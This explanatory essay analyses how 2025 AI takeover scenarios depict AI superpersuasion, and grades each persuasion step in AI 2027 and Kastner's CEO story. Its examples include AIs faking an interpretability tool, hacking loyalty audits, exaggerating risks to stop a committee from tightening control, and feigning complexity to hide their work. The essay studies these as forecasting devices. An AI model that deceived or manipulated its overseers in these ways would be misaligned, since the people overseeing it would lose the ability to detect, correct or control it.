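# Asserted and depicted superpersuasion in AI takeover scenarios

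## What AI scenario forecasts are and how they use persuasion

A narrative forecast, or scenario, is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Some writers offer theirs as a prediction, others as an illustration of an argument they have made elsewhere. Several scenarios from 2025 end with an AI system, or a person who controls one, holding power over most of the world. To get there, the AI needs people to cooperate, and the writers often credit it with more persuasive skill than any human has but rarely write down what it says.

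A scenario forecast looks like fiction, but it makes claims about the actual world, with years, institutions and quantities that readers can later compare with events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best known of these texts, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Readers still disagree about its genre. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* review recommends reading it both as a scenario forecast and as speculative fiction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, finds it vivid, with flourishes that remind him of a thriller.

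Unlike a scenario, which follows one path and leaves out the odds, a probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, and anyone can score it once the deadline has passed. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes that nobody can comfortably write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in a story. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Yet every added detail makes the whole path less likely. If a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80 per cent chance given everything before it, the whole path has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point without the arithmetic in the online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone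 Dies*, their 2025 book, which contains a scenario of its own. They add that many paths can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome may be easier to predict than the route to it.

Governments and companies have long used sets of scenarios for planning, which serve a different purpose from narrative forecasts. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), presents five futures side by side so that officials can look for policies that would work across them. A narrative forecast such as *AI 2027* follows a single course of events, or one that forks.

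Scenario writers accept the long odds against a detailed forecast because, they say, working out the details shows them what they don't know. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had tried the method four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. To stay realistic he had to keep asking "but actually though, what would really happen in this situation?", and he reported that this made it painfully obvious how little he knew. The AI Futures Project gives a more practical example. Its writers wanted a later story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Writing out the agreement, which an abstract call for a treaty would not have required, showed them that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist, so they went back and added an earlier crash programme to build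 it.

The same writers acknowledge the danger that someone who writes a concrete story may grow more confident in it while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. An AI convincing a committee can easily be one of those parts, since the writer can move the plot forward without working out what the AI said. Such an omission is a flaw by the writers' own standard. In a note on the period when the AIs in *AI 2027* overtake the best humans in most fields, Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the project would lose much of its value if they simply claimed that the system's intelligence let it find a way to win.

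### Four scenarios from 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research until its systems surpass people at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend, and escape all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises the company in time, and a small oversight committee ends up with enormous power. The authors have since added that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

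Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI whose developer sets it to work on a large batch of mathematics problems. A global pandemic follows in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the story with its own video retelling. The story ends in human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not a prediction. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, explains that they chose a plot that was plausible and easy to write, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

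Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) follows an AI called U3 that secretly gains control of its developer's computers, uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and then releases engineered diseases. U3 also recruits human collaborators.

In the fourth story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the villain is a human. Alex Kastner wrote it for the AI Futures Project in October 2025. The head of OpenBrain has an AI train the company's other models to be secretly loyal to him, and those models then manage the government, rival companies and the public on his behalf. Members of the project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself.

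### Why the AI has to persuade anyone

The AI in a takeover scenario starts as software on other people's computers, and the people who run them can switch it off. It has no body and no legal authority to sign a contract, sit on a board or command soldiers. Until it has its own robots or weapons, it needs some people to act for it and others to leave it alone. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the first need, noting that an AI could convince humans to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself. *Levels of superpersuasion* doubts the more extreme claims about superpersuasion but still counts it among the few ways an AI without a body could start causing physical harm. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI that picks a portfolio of ambitious people and helps them take over a country, though it says quicker routes probably exist.

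Persuading humans not to interfere gets less attention and may matter more. An AI that runs a company's research already has most of what its goals require, as long as nobody audits it or shuts it down. In Kastner's story, the model has to talk the members of an oversight committee out of seizing more control over it, and success leaves the existing arrangement in place. The fictional researchers in *AI 2027* anticipate the opposite case and build detectors for several things, including attempts to persuade humans to hand over more power.

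A persuasion step is a point in a scenario where events continue only because an AI has changed what some person or group believes or does. For example, an AI might write flattering speeches for a senator who later casts the deciding vote against shutting it down. This is a persuasion step if the senator would have voted the other way without the AI's flattery. The speeches are just background if nothing later in the plot depends on them. Hacking an alarm to switch it off is not a persuasion step, because nobody changed their mind.

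### What counts as superpersuasion

Superpersuasion is the ability to influence people's beliefs or actions clearly better than the most persuasive humans can. The idea reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Fox News reported the remark in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023). The post had about 4.5 million views by the time Tadepalli reproduced it in November 2026.

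Altman's prediction covers the order in which AI capabilities arrive as well as the strength of persuasion. That order is useful to a storyteller because an AI that becomes persuasive early can rely on people's cooperation before it can do without them. Altman later said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that he worries more about AI that persuades people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. Not everyone who believes in superpersuasion accepts his order of events. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, regards superpersuasion as one of the most important dangers from AI but now thinks it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automatic.

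People who argue about superpersuasion often mean different things by it. Some mean that an AI uses talk alone to win the agreement of a listener who is free to refuse. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who has this sense in mind when he says he is confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. Others count everything a skilled manipulator might do, including lies, blackmail and bribes.

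Academic usage tends to distinguish persuasion, deception and manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in a paper from Google DeepMind, collect definitions from several research groups. One defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs. Another defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some aim other than the truth, and a third analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Bribery fits the first definition badly, because a person can take a bribe without changing their beliefs.

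Linch uses skill to separate persuasion from other kinds of influence. Persuasion in this sense includes lying, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and changing what people expect others to do, as when each general comes to believe that all the others support a coup. It excludes "unskilled" coercion and payment, and Linch's example is a robot pointing a gun at somebody. The distinction is sensible but blurry, because it takes skill to find the one official who will take a bribe and to work out how much to offer.

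A small experiment on the prediction market site Manifold shows why giving an AI money makes its persuasiveness hard to judge. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes how the writer of the site's newsletter set up a market on whether its users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", after he had promised to try hard to settle it as "no". He had given them about a 20 per cent chance, but he gave in after a month of threats, jokes, personal appeals and pledges of roughly $4,000 to charity. One reader commented that blackmail and bribery work best, and that an AI able to find out everyone's secrets would trivially surpass humans at persuasion. The writer was more doubtful. He had noticed that each side's efforts provoked the other to try harder, and that bribes were much more effective in combination with other methods. He also pointed out that a large enough offer works whether a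 human or a machine makes it, so if somebody hands an AI the cash, it is unclear whether to credit the AI or the cash. The experiment involved one man in a game with low stakes, so it is little evidence of how officials would behave, but the question about credit applies to any scenario in which the AI has a budget.

How broadly persuasion is defined affects what a reader has to accept in a persuasion step. Under a broad definition, U3's fabricated intelligence in Clymer's plot counts as persuasion, and it is believable partly because human spies have also forged documents. Under a narrow definition it is fraud, and is not evidence about whether an AI could argue a government into a war. If a writer shows the broad ability and then relies on the narrow one, the first does not support the second.

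### Asserted and depicted persuasion, and two charges

Teachers of fiction writing tell their students to "show, don't tell". Instead of reporting that a man was cruel, the writer has him do something cruel and lets the reader draw the conclusion. Every novelist tells some of the time because no book has room to dramatise everything, so the advice applies to whatever the reader most needs to believe.

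A writer asserts persuasion by saying only that the AI is persuasive or that it persuaded someone: "By March the system was more persuasive than any human alive. It spoke to the four members of the audit board, and they withdrew their objection." A writer depicts persuasion by showing what the AI said or showed, to whom, and why it worked: "The system sent the board's chair a costing which showed that eleven hospitals would lose their scheduling service during the audit. She had promised those hospitals in public that this would not happen, and she moved the audit to June." A reader of the depicted version can object that the chair would have asked for a second costing, or that the other three members would have outvoted her. The asserted version gives the reader no such details to dispute, which opens it to two criticisms.

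One complaint is plot convenience. The AI becomes irresistible exactly when the plot requires people to give way, and to exactly the degree required. *AI 2027 as sci fi* makes a similar criticism of Safer-4, the obedient superintelligence that rescues humanity in the gentler ending, calling it a "plot device". A convenient step may still be true, but the complaint is that the story gives no reason to believe it other than that the plot requires it.

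The other charge is that nobody could prove the step wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a whole in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They are criticizing the book's claim that AIs will develop alien goals and do not discuss persuasion in particular, but the same reasoning applies to it. If a writer says that some later AI will be able to talk anyone into anything, no failure by a present-day system counts against the claim, even though researchers already measure how well present-day systems persuade. How serious this problem is depends on the writer's aim. Kokotajlo and colleagues want readers to check their forecast against events, so a step that nobody can check is a defect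 by their own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares can fall back on the arguments that their story illustrates, but those arguments then have to establish that an AI could do the persuading.

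## How to tell asserted persuasion from depicted persuasion in a scenario

Long scenarios usually mix assertion and depiction. A writer may call the AI irresistible in one sentence, report its success in the next, and put the only real detail in a footnote. Two readers can then disagree about whether the story shows any persuasion, because one remembers the claim and the other the footnote. They can settle most of that disagreement by listing every persuasion step in the story and grading each by what the writer shows of it.

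### Making the list

The reader first lists every point at which a person or an institution helps the AI, including by leaving it alone, and then asks whether the plot would have continued the same way if they had refused. The list leaves out help that the scenario mentions only as a possibility. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the company continues with an AI that its own researchers distrust. *AI 2027* mentions that the AI may blackmail a stubborn official, but no later event depends on an official having given in.

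Persuasion also requires that something reach the person whose mind changes. AI in Context quotes a passage from the Sable story in which the AI could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. This avoids alarming the engineers, but Sable tells them nothing, so it is concealment. Forgeries such as U3's fabricated intelligence in Clymer's story do count as persuasion, at least under the broad definition. Bargains between two AIs do not, because no person changes their mind. Ordinary pay does not count either, because workers who move to the new factory zones for "eye-popping salaries", as in *AI 2027*, are taking a good job.

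A separate list of the places where humans persuade each other shows how much detail the writer normally gives to persuasion. Scenario writers summarize heavily, and one who covers a cabinet argument in half a sentence may be treating the AI's persuasion no differently from anyone else's.

### The five grades

Suppose an AI needs a regulator to approve a power line to its data centre. A writer could describe this at five levels of detail.

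| Grade | What the writer gives the reader | The power line at that grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A trait | "The system was the most persuasive negotiator on Earth. The permit came through in May." |
| 1 | A result | "The system convinced the regulator to grant the permit." |
| 2 | A method | "It played on the regulator's fear of blackouts, and she granted the permit." |
| 3 | The content, in paraphrase | "It told her that the county would run short of power on eleven evenings that winter without the new line, and she granted the permit." |
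| 4 | The words or the evidence, with the target's response | "It sent her a list of the eleven evenings. She had her own engineers check three of them, the figures matched, and she signed." |

Grades 0 and 1 are asserted persuasion and grade 4 is depicted persuasion. At grade 2 a reader can ask whether regulators fear blackouts, but has no claim to examine until grade 3. At grade 4 the reader can also object to the regulator's behaviour, for example by saying that a careful official would have checked all eleven evenings.

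Grade 0 is rare, because most writers at least report that somebody gave in. A footnote to Alex Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project is close to a pure case. It sketches another way the villain, who heads an AI company, could become president. The vice president resigns over a scandal, and the President, who takes advice from a copy of the AI, nominates the villain as the replacement. Kastner doesn't write that the AI recommended the villain, so the reader has to infer it from the remark that everyone is talking to a "very persuasive superintelligence".

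A step's grade depends on the most specific detail the writer gives about it, wherever that detail appears. A footnote counts if it describes the event. An essay arguing that superpersuasion is possible does not, so the appendix on superpersuasion that *AI 2027* refers readers to does not change the story's grades. "After a long conversation" specifies a channel but not a method. Quoted words do not raise the grade if they could be about any subject. A step that falls between two grades should get the higher one, because the criticism being tested is that scenarios only ever assert persuasion.

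The grades measure how much a step gives the reader to argue with. A step can therefore be weak at grade 4, or describe exactly what would happen at grade 1.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

By November 2027 in AI 2027, OpenBrain answers to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee has voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some researchers correctly suspect of working against them. Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of it. Agent-5 begins its campaign for more freedom in the chapter "November 2027: Superhuman Politicking", and by the end of 2028 its factories are making a million robots a month.

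Between those two points *AI 2027* contains nine steps in which Agent-5 persuades somebody. The table adds three exchanges between humans for comparison.

| Who persuades whom | What the reader is shown | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 persuades the Oversight Committee that it is safe | A fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test and reports that the thoughts are harmless; the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom | 4 |
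| Agent-5 persuades the committee that more autonomy would pay off | A list of promised benefits, from better-run power plants to victory over China; the committee is jubilant | 3 |
| Agent-5 wins the trust of senior officials | Excellent work, charismatic video avatars, engaging conversation | 2 |
| Agent-5 steers officials by trading favours | A sample sentence about "Senator X" with a blank for its subject | 2 |
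| Agent-5 gets the authorities to follow its recommendations | "Extremely compelling advice", which they almost always accept | 1 |
| A safety case gets Agent-5 released to the public | The claim that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors | 3 |
| Agent-5 advises politicians on people who have lost their jobs | The politicians become unusually generous | 1 |
| Agent-5 calms the people who still suspect it | They "mellow out" after long conversations | 1 |
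| Agent-5 convinces the US military that it needs new weapons | The weapons China is supposedly building and the ones Agent-5 offers in return; the generals set aside their doubts | 3 |
| Humans only: OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to reject a pause | One question and a nod | 4 |
| Humans only: Chinese safety experts frighten their own leader | They have "presented a case" | 1 |
| Humans only: a worrier argues with a sceptic | Four lines of dialogue | 4 |

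The highest grade for an AI depends on a footnote. The main text alone would earn grade 2, because Agent-5 knows what evidence would reassure the committee and arranges for it to appear. The footnote adds the fake tool, which supposedly does mechanistic interpretability (working out what an AI is thinking from its internal workings). The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign, so testing it makes people trust it more. The scenario also explains why the committee is easy to persuade: it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

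A reader can argue with all of this, for example by objecting that the committee might have insisted on a second tool built without Agent-5's help, or asked why the tool came from the system under suspicion. But the step only just reaches grade 4, because no committee member tries the tool or asks about it. A stricter grader would call it a 3.

Agent-5's line about favours depicts a method of persuasion but leaves out the details needed to judge whether it would work. The line, Agent-5's only quoted speech in these chapters, reads "I've heard from Senator X that she's interested in such-and-such", and goes on to suggest that she might support "our agenda" in return. The senator has no name, the favour and the agenda are unspecified, and the official who hears the suggestion gives no reply. The method is quite a good one, since an adviser whom both sides of a deal consult will know what each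 of them wants. The missing details would have been easy to supply. If the senator wanted a dam in her state and Agent-5's listener wanted her vote on chip exports, the step would rise to grade 3, and a reader who knows Congress could say whether the trade was likely.

The sentence about suspicious people who "mellow out" makes a stronger claim with less support than any other in the table. These people should be the hardest for Agent-5 to win over, since they expect an AI to deceive them and have been warning others about it. AI 2027 attributes their change of heart to a long conversation with an AI that is "so darn lovable and wise", but doesn't show how the conversation persuaded them. It does limit the claim by saying that they "often" mellow.

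A footnote just before that sentence describes how the suspicious people argue. A worrier says that nobody can trust the AIs. A sceptic answers that the safety cases, the documents arguing that the system is safe, are pretty convincing and that nothing bad has happened. The worrier objects that the safety cases were written by superintelligent AIs, fall short of proof and contain "some subtly flawed assumptions". The sceptic loses patience and accuses the worrier of refusing to admit a mistake.

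This exchange gets grade 4 because it shows what both speakers say and how they respond, but both are human. The technical part is also incomplete, because the worrier never names a flawed assumption. The footnote does show how persuasion spreads secondhand, with a human now defending documents that an AI wrote. But to believe in the mellowing, readers would need to see Agent-5 talk to the worrier and the worrier give way.

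The scenario shows more of how Agent-5 persuades the generals. Agent-5 tells them that China is using its AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It offers to match these weapons within a few months, and a footnote lists some of what it would provide, such as undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines. The generals dislike taking humans out of the loop but agree to it. Agent-5 demonstrates its abilities by beating everyone in every wargame, but the reader sees no evidence of the Chinese threat, such as a satellite photograph.

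AI 2027 also leaves open how much of the warning is false. The Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing, and by 2029 both countries are "bristling with new weapons". If the warning was mostly true, Agent-5 had less persuading to do. The same issue is clearer in the safety case, where a footnote confirms the claim that Agent-5 would refuse to help criminals and terrorists. The danger comes from Agent-5's own plans, which that claim does not cover.

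The human exchanges show that a grade is a poor measure of an argument's quality. China's leader has offered unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods. The reader sees the whole exchange and can tell how thin the argument is. The Chinese safety experts, who are also human, get only grade 1. Their case leaves China's leader "genuinely scared", but *AI 2027* includes none of it. Some of the assertion in the scenario is therefore ordinary compression and has nothing to do with superhuman ability.

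One of the clearest attempts at persuasion in the scenario fails in the slowdown ending. When researchers in the race ending ask Agent-4 to explain its work, it pretends that the research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. They grow more suspicious, but the company ignores their memos, as it has ignored earlier ones. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way and brings in dozens of outside experts, who isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and put the same questions to each. The copies all give the same excuse, but the experts know the subject and keep asking about details. Unable to agree on a story, the copies contradict one another until the team works out what Agent-4 was hiding. This is only grade 3, because the scenario paraphrases the excuse. But readers can compare how two audiences respond to the same lie and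 see that the expertise and follow-up questions made the difference.

### Kastner's story

Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project has seven steps in which an AI persuades someone. In the first, OpenBrain's chief executive asks an unmonitored copy of Agent-3 whether he could give the company's AIs a secret loyalty to himself. The copy believes it could do this if he had some monitors switched off, some logs altered and some databases opened to it. He becomes more convinced as he discusses the plan. Kastner paraphrases what the AI says and describes how the chief executive responds, so this step is grade 3. The chief executive raised the idea himself, so the AI only had to convince him it would work.

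Some months later, several members of the Oversight Committee think about grabbing more power over Agent-4. Kastner describes Agent-4 as "superhumanly perceptive and persuasive" and reports that it talks them out of the idea by "pointing out (and exaggerating) the risks". They are scared and settle for the control they have. The passage gives a trait, a method and a response, but doesn't specify the risks. Agent-4 may have warned them of prison, of the President's anger or of a rival on the committee who would expose them. These threats would work on different people, so a reader who doesn't know which one Agent-4 chose can't judge whether it would stop an ambitious official, and the step stays at grade 2.

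Agent-5 then lobbies the government to merge all American computing power into one project, arguing that the country needs a strong lead over China. The President shuts down the rival projects under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry. This barely qualifies as grade 3, because the reader gets one reason and no details.

The best step in the story follows from that merger. The heads of the rival companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AIs inspect Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. Agent-5 recognises the tests, rearranges its internals to fool them and hacks the testing equipment, so the tests find nothing. The rivals still don't believe the results, but the government and the committee do, partly because the rivals really are envious and partly because nobody wants to give up the strongest AI during a race with China. Kastner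 gives one piece of evidence, two audiences and a reason for each reaction. This earns grade 4 and is a fuller depiction than the fake tool in *AI 2027*, because some of the people who see the evidence reject it.

After this the detail thins out, and the remaining three steps all get grade 2:

- Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches, tells him what to post and tilts social media feeds in his favour. The public comes to admire him, and an ally of his wins the presidency. Kastner quotes no speech and no post.
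- Agent-5 times the growth of his power so that few people protest. The President bungles a crisis and the chief executive rescues him. Congress passes a disastrous law and backs down at his urging. Kastner does not specify the crisis or the law.
- Other countries accept a rule that whoever reaches a part of space first owns it. They do so after gifts of technology and "the right messaging from Agent-5".

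The word "right" in that last phrase, like "such-and-such", leaves out the content of the messages. It identifies them only by their success, so a reader who doubts that India or Brazil would sign away the solar system has no argument to rebut.

The story gives more detail when humans persuade each other. An adviser tells the President that "we wouldn't let private companies control nukes" and shouldn't let them control AI hackers either, and the President signs the order that creates the committee. This exchange is grade 4. The chief executive gets the access he needs by telling a few submissive employees that he is running a secret investigation into insider threats. The lie is believable because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Kastner paraphrases the lie, which makes it grade 3, but unlike with the warning to the committee, the reader knows what the chief executive said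 and why these particular employees would go along with it.

### The Sable story

Sable uses more methods of persuasion than the AIs in the other two stories. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, describes how copies of Sable befriend isolated people, run social media personas through human proxies, and pose as remote freelancers, using generated video in job interviews. They also create divisions between rival companies and their researchers, and try to get into biological laboratories by bribing scientists and promoting automated equipment. These are all methods, so they get grade 2. Sable also "influences lobbyists", which gets grade 1 because it is a result with no method given. These grades are minimums, since a study guide is a summary and the book may give more detail on any of these points.

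Two incidents reach at least grade 3. In the first, the plague comes from a virology institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher, who explains that he was trying to make a virus that would cure several diseases, as his AI had suggested. The reader learns who the target was, what the suggestion promised him and what he did about it. However, the logs show that his AI repeatedly warned him against the plan. If Sable falsified them, that was a separate persuasion step, aimed at the investigators. In the second incident, a comic one, a group of neighbours plays bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, which is one of the accidents that help the virus escape.

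Yudkowsky and Soares include many methods on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they wanted this part of the story to be slow and comprehensible, and to show how many options an escaped AI would have. In the book's resources, they add that they offer several alternatives at one step where they can. A chapter written this way will name many methods and develop few of them. Listing ten ways to get into a laboratory makes it more believable that one would succeed only if each has some chance of working, which a bare list does not show.

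### What the count shows

*AI 2027* and Kastner's story together have sixteen steps in which an AI persuades someone. Two get grade 4, five get grade 3, six get grade 2, three get grade 1 and none gets grade 0. Another reader would split some steps and merge others, which would change the totals by a few, but most steps would still get one of the middle grades.

These two scenarios therefore do more than assert persuasion, since in thirteen of the sixteen steps the reader learns at least how the AI went about it. But full depiction is rare, and a strict grader would find none if they wanted to see someone on the committee use the fake tool or read about a particular test in the audit. The most common failing is to name a method but leave out the message. A critic who complains of "mere assertion" invites the reply that the story does explain what the AI did, so it is more accurate to ask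 which risks Agent-4 exaggerated or what Senator X wanted.

The grades also vary with the kind of persuasion. Both of the 4s involve falsified technical evidence, a rigged tool in one story and a rigged audit in the other. All three of the 1s involve Agent-5 advising people or talking to them. Writers can describe a forgery in a sentence, because the reader only needs to know what it seemed to prove and why nobody caught it. When the AI wins people over by talking, writers at best paraphrase what it said. So the complaint applies most strongly to superpersuasion in the narrow sense, and much less to the broad sense that includes fraud.

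A low grade matters more when more of the scenario depends on the step. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs the committee's trust before it can do almost anything else, and *AI 2027* supports that step better than any other. Control of weapons is the next most important step, and it gets grade 3. The generosity of politicians gets grade 1, but a reader who doubts that they were persuaded can imagine them buying off angry voters on their own initiative. Kastner's warning to the committee is a more serious gap. If the committee members had ignored Agent-4 and taken control of it, they might have discovered whom it was working for.

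In the graded chapters of *AI 2027* and in Kastner's narrative, every quoted argument that gets a response comes from a human. The AI has one quoted line, and it contains a blank. The human arguments are ordinary: a question about winning, a comparison with nuclear weapons, and a complaint about safety documents. A writer can write these because a fictional president's adviser only has to sound as clever as a real one.

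## Why an author cannot simply write the AI's winning argument

Scenario writers can imagine what a president's adviser would say, but it is harder for them to write the words of an AI more persuasive than any human. If a human author could write the AI's winning argument, that argument would not be beyond human ability. Science fiction writers encountered the general form of this problem decades ago and call it Vinge's law, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge: a fictional character cannot be much smarter than its author.

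### A rejected story

The first story Vinge sold in the United States was "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966. He thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and the magazine's editor, John Campbell, sent a rejection that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled the letter in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces. (Arbital is a website of explanatory articles on AI and mathematics.)

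Vinge concluded from the letter that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or, as one television comedy did, after they have gone senile. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he described two more workarounds. A writer can invent a disaster that sets civilisation back to a level readers can follow, or divide the galaxy into zones that limit technology, as Vinge did in his space operas.

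Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, kept his superintelligent characters offstage. Chiang (2000), a very short story in the journal *Nature*, is written as a human's commentary on what is left for human scientists to do once "metahumans" have overtaken them, and the metahumans never speak in it. In a later essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Chiang says that superintelligence "imposes a limit on the kind of narratives one can tell about it".

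A writer depicting an AI takeover can't use most of these options, because the AI is the main character and is at its most capable. The writer can still keep the difficult moments offstage. In Kastner's story, Agent-4 talks to members of the oversight committee, and the reader learns afterwards that they changed their minds. Asserting persuasion this way is an old and respectable technique. But Vinge and Chiang only had to keep a story intelligible, while a forecaster also wants readers to believe the meeting would end that way.

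Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the law its usual wording, "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors". An author who knew how a much smarter character would think would have to be that smart too. Arbital illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally good chess by making those moves.

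James Wallace Harris, writing on the blog Classics of Science Fiction in 2025, calls Campbell's verdict silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and about atomic bombs before 1945. Harris also lists novels with believable superior minds, such as Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns Charlie, a janitor with a low IQ, into a genius who masters languages and excels academically. These achievements are easy to believe, but a reader can accept that Charlie made a discovery without being able to check his research. The comparison with space travel is weaker still when the subject is persuasion, because an author can describe a rocket without building one, while writing out an argument produces the argument itself, which the reader can judge immediately.

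### Cheating the law

Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters describes three ways to make a character look smarter than the author. The author can plant useful resources in earlier chapters, while the character has to improvise a solution. The author can also set only puzzles that the character is able to solve, or declare that a good-sounding plan works, although many such plans fail in real life. Yudkowsky warns that "You cannot get something for nothing", and thinks these tricks have limits.

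According to Arbital, Larry Niven, also a science fiction writer, has observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. He added that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write, so this trick mostly makes a character faster. *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, a question-and-answer page for writers, also suggests starting from the solution and working backwards, and getting help from people smarter than oneself.

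A scenario writer could use all of this on a persuasion step. Suppose an AI has ten seconds to answer a general's objection. The writer can spend a month on the answer, show drafts to three retired generals and keep the version that troubled them most. The result should be better than anything a human adviser would come up with in ten seconds, and so superhuman in at least one respect. *AI 2027* already drew on this sort of help for its plot, through tabletop exercises and outside comments.

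These tricks are harmless in a novel, where the character only needs to seem brilliant, but they can bias a forecast. Planting resources may mean giving the AI a secret about the one official whose vote matters, and picking the puzzles may mean giving it only gullible targets. A writer can defend either choice by explaining why the AI would have the secret or why a gullible person would hold that job. *AI 2027*, for example, explains why its committee is inclined to trust Agent-5. Declaring that the plan worked can't be defended this way, because the reader wants to know whether it would work. *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, from the podcast Writing Excuses, recommends something similar, which is to have the other characters react as if someone is very smart so that the reader accepts it. That is sound advice for a thriller, and it explains how someone reading a forecast as a story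 can fail to notice a grade 1 step.

### The chess defence

A defender of asserted persuasion can accept Vinge's law and use it as an excuse. When a club player plays the world champion, any spectator can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* generalises that people become less confident about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The article denies that this leaves us helpless, because people knew what sort of position Deep Blue was trying to reach and so could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. On this view, "the committee was convinced" predicts the result, and a critic who wants to read the AI's argument is asking for the equivalent of the champion's moves.

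*AI 2027* makes the same comparison in Appendix L, which says that guessing the strategy of a system that surpasses the best humans is like trying to predict the chess moves of a much better player. The scenario still describes concrete moves instead of saying only that the AI's intelligence let it find a way to win, and its writers found that being specific taught them a good deal about the strategic landscape. They are not attached to these particular moves, having explored many other branches, and they invite readers to write a different continuation from wherever the story first seems to go wrong. Readers can't easily do that at a step where a scenario gives only the result.

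They leave out the most extreme kind of persuasion for a separate reason. In Appendix O, they doubt that even a superintelligence could type some text that would make a typical person betray their country. The chess comparison, by contrast, assumes the AI would win.

Ratings are one good reason for chess players to assume that the stronger player will win. In the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by *d* rating points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, so the favourite is very likely to win a match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, or 58 per cent of the points, which the formula predicts for a lead of just under 60. With a lead that small, the weaker player often wins a game, as Kasparov did. The assumption is therefore safe only when the gap is large or the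 match is long.

Chess also has a long public record, summarised in *Chess and Informatics*, that let people follow programs as they caught up with human players. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating a program 4.5 to 1.5, but the program won one game, the first a computer had won against a master. A program earned a master's rating in 1981, two programs beat grandmasters in 1988, and Deep Blue's victory followed in 1997.

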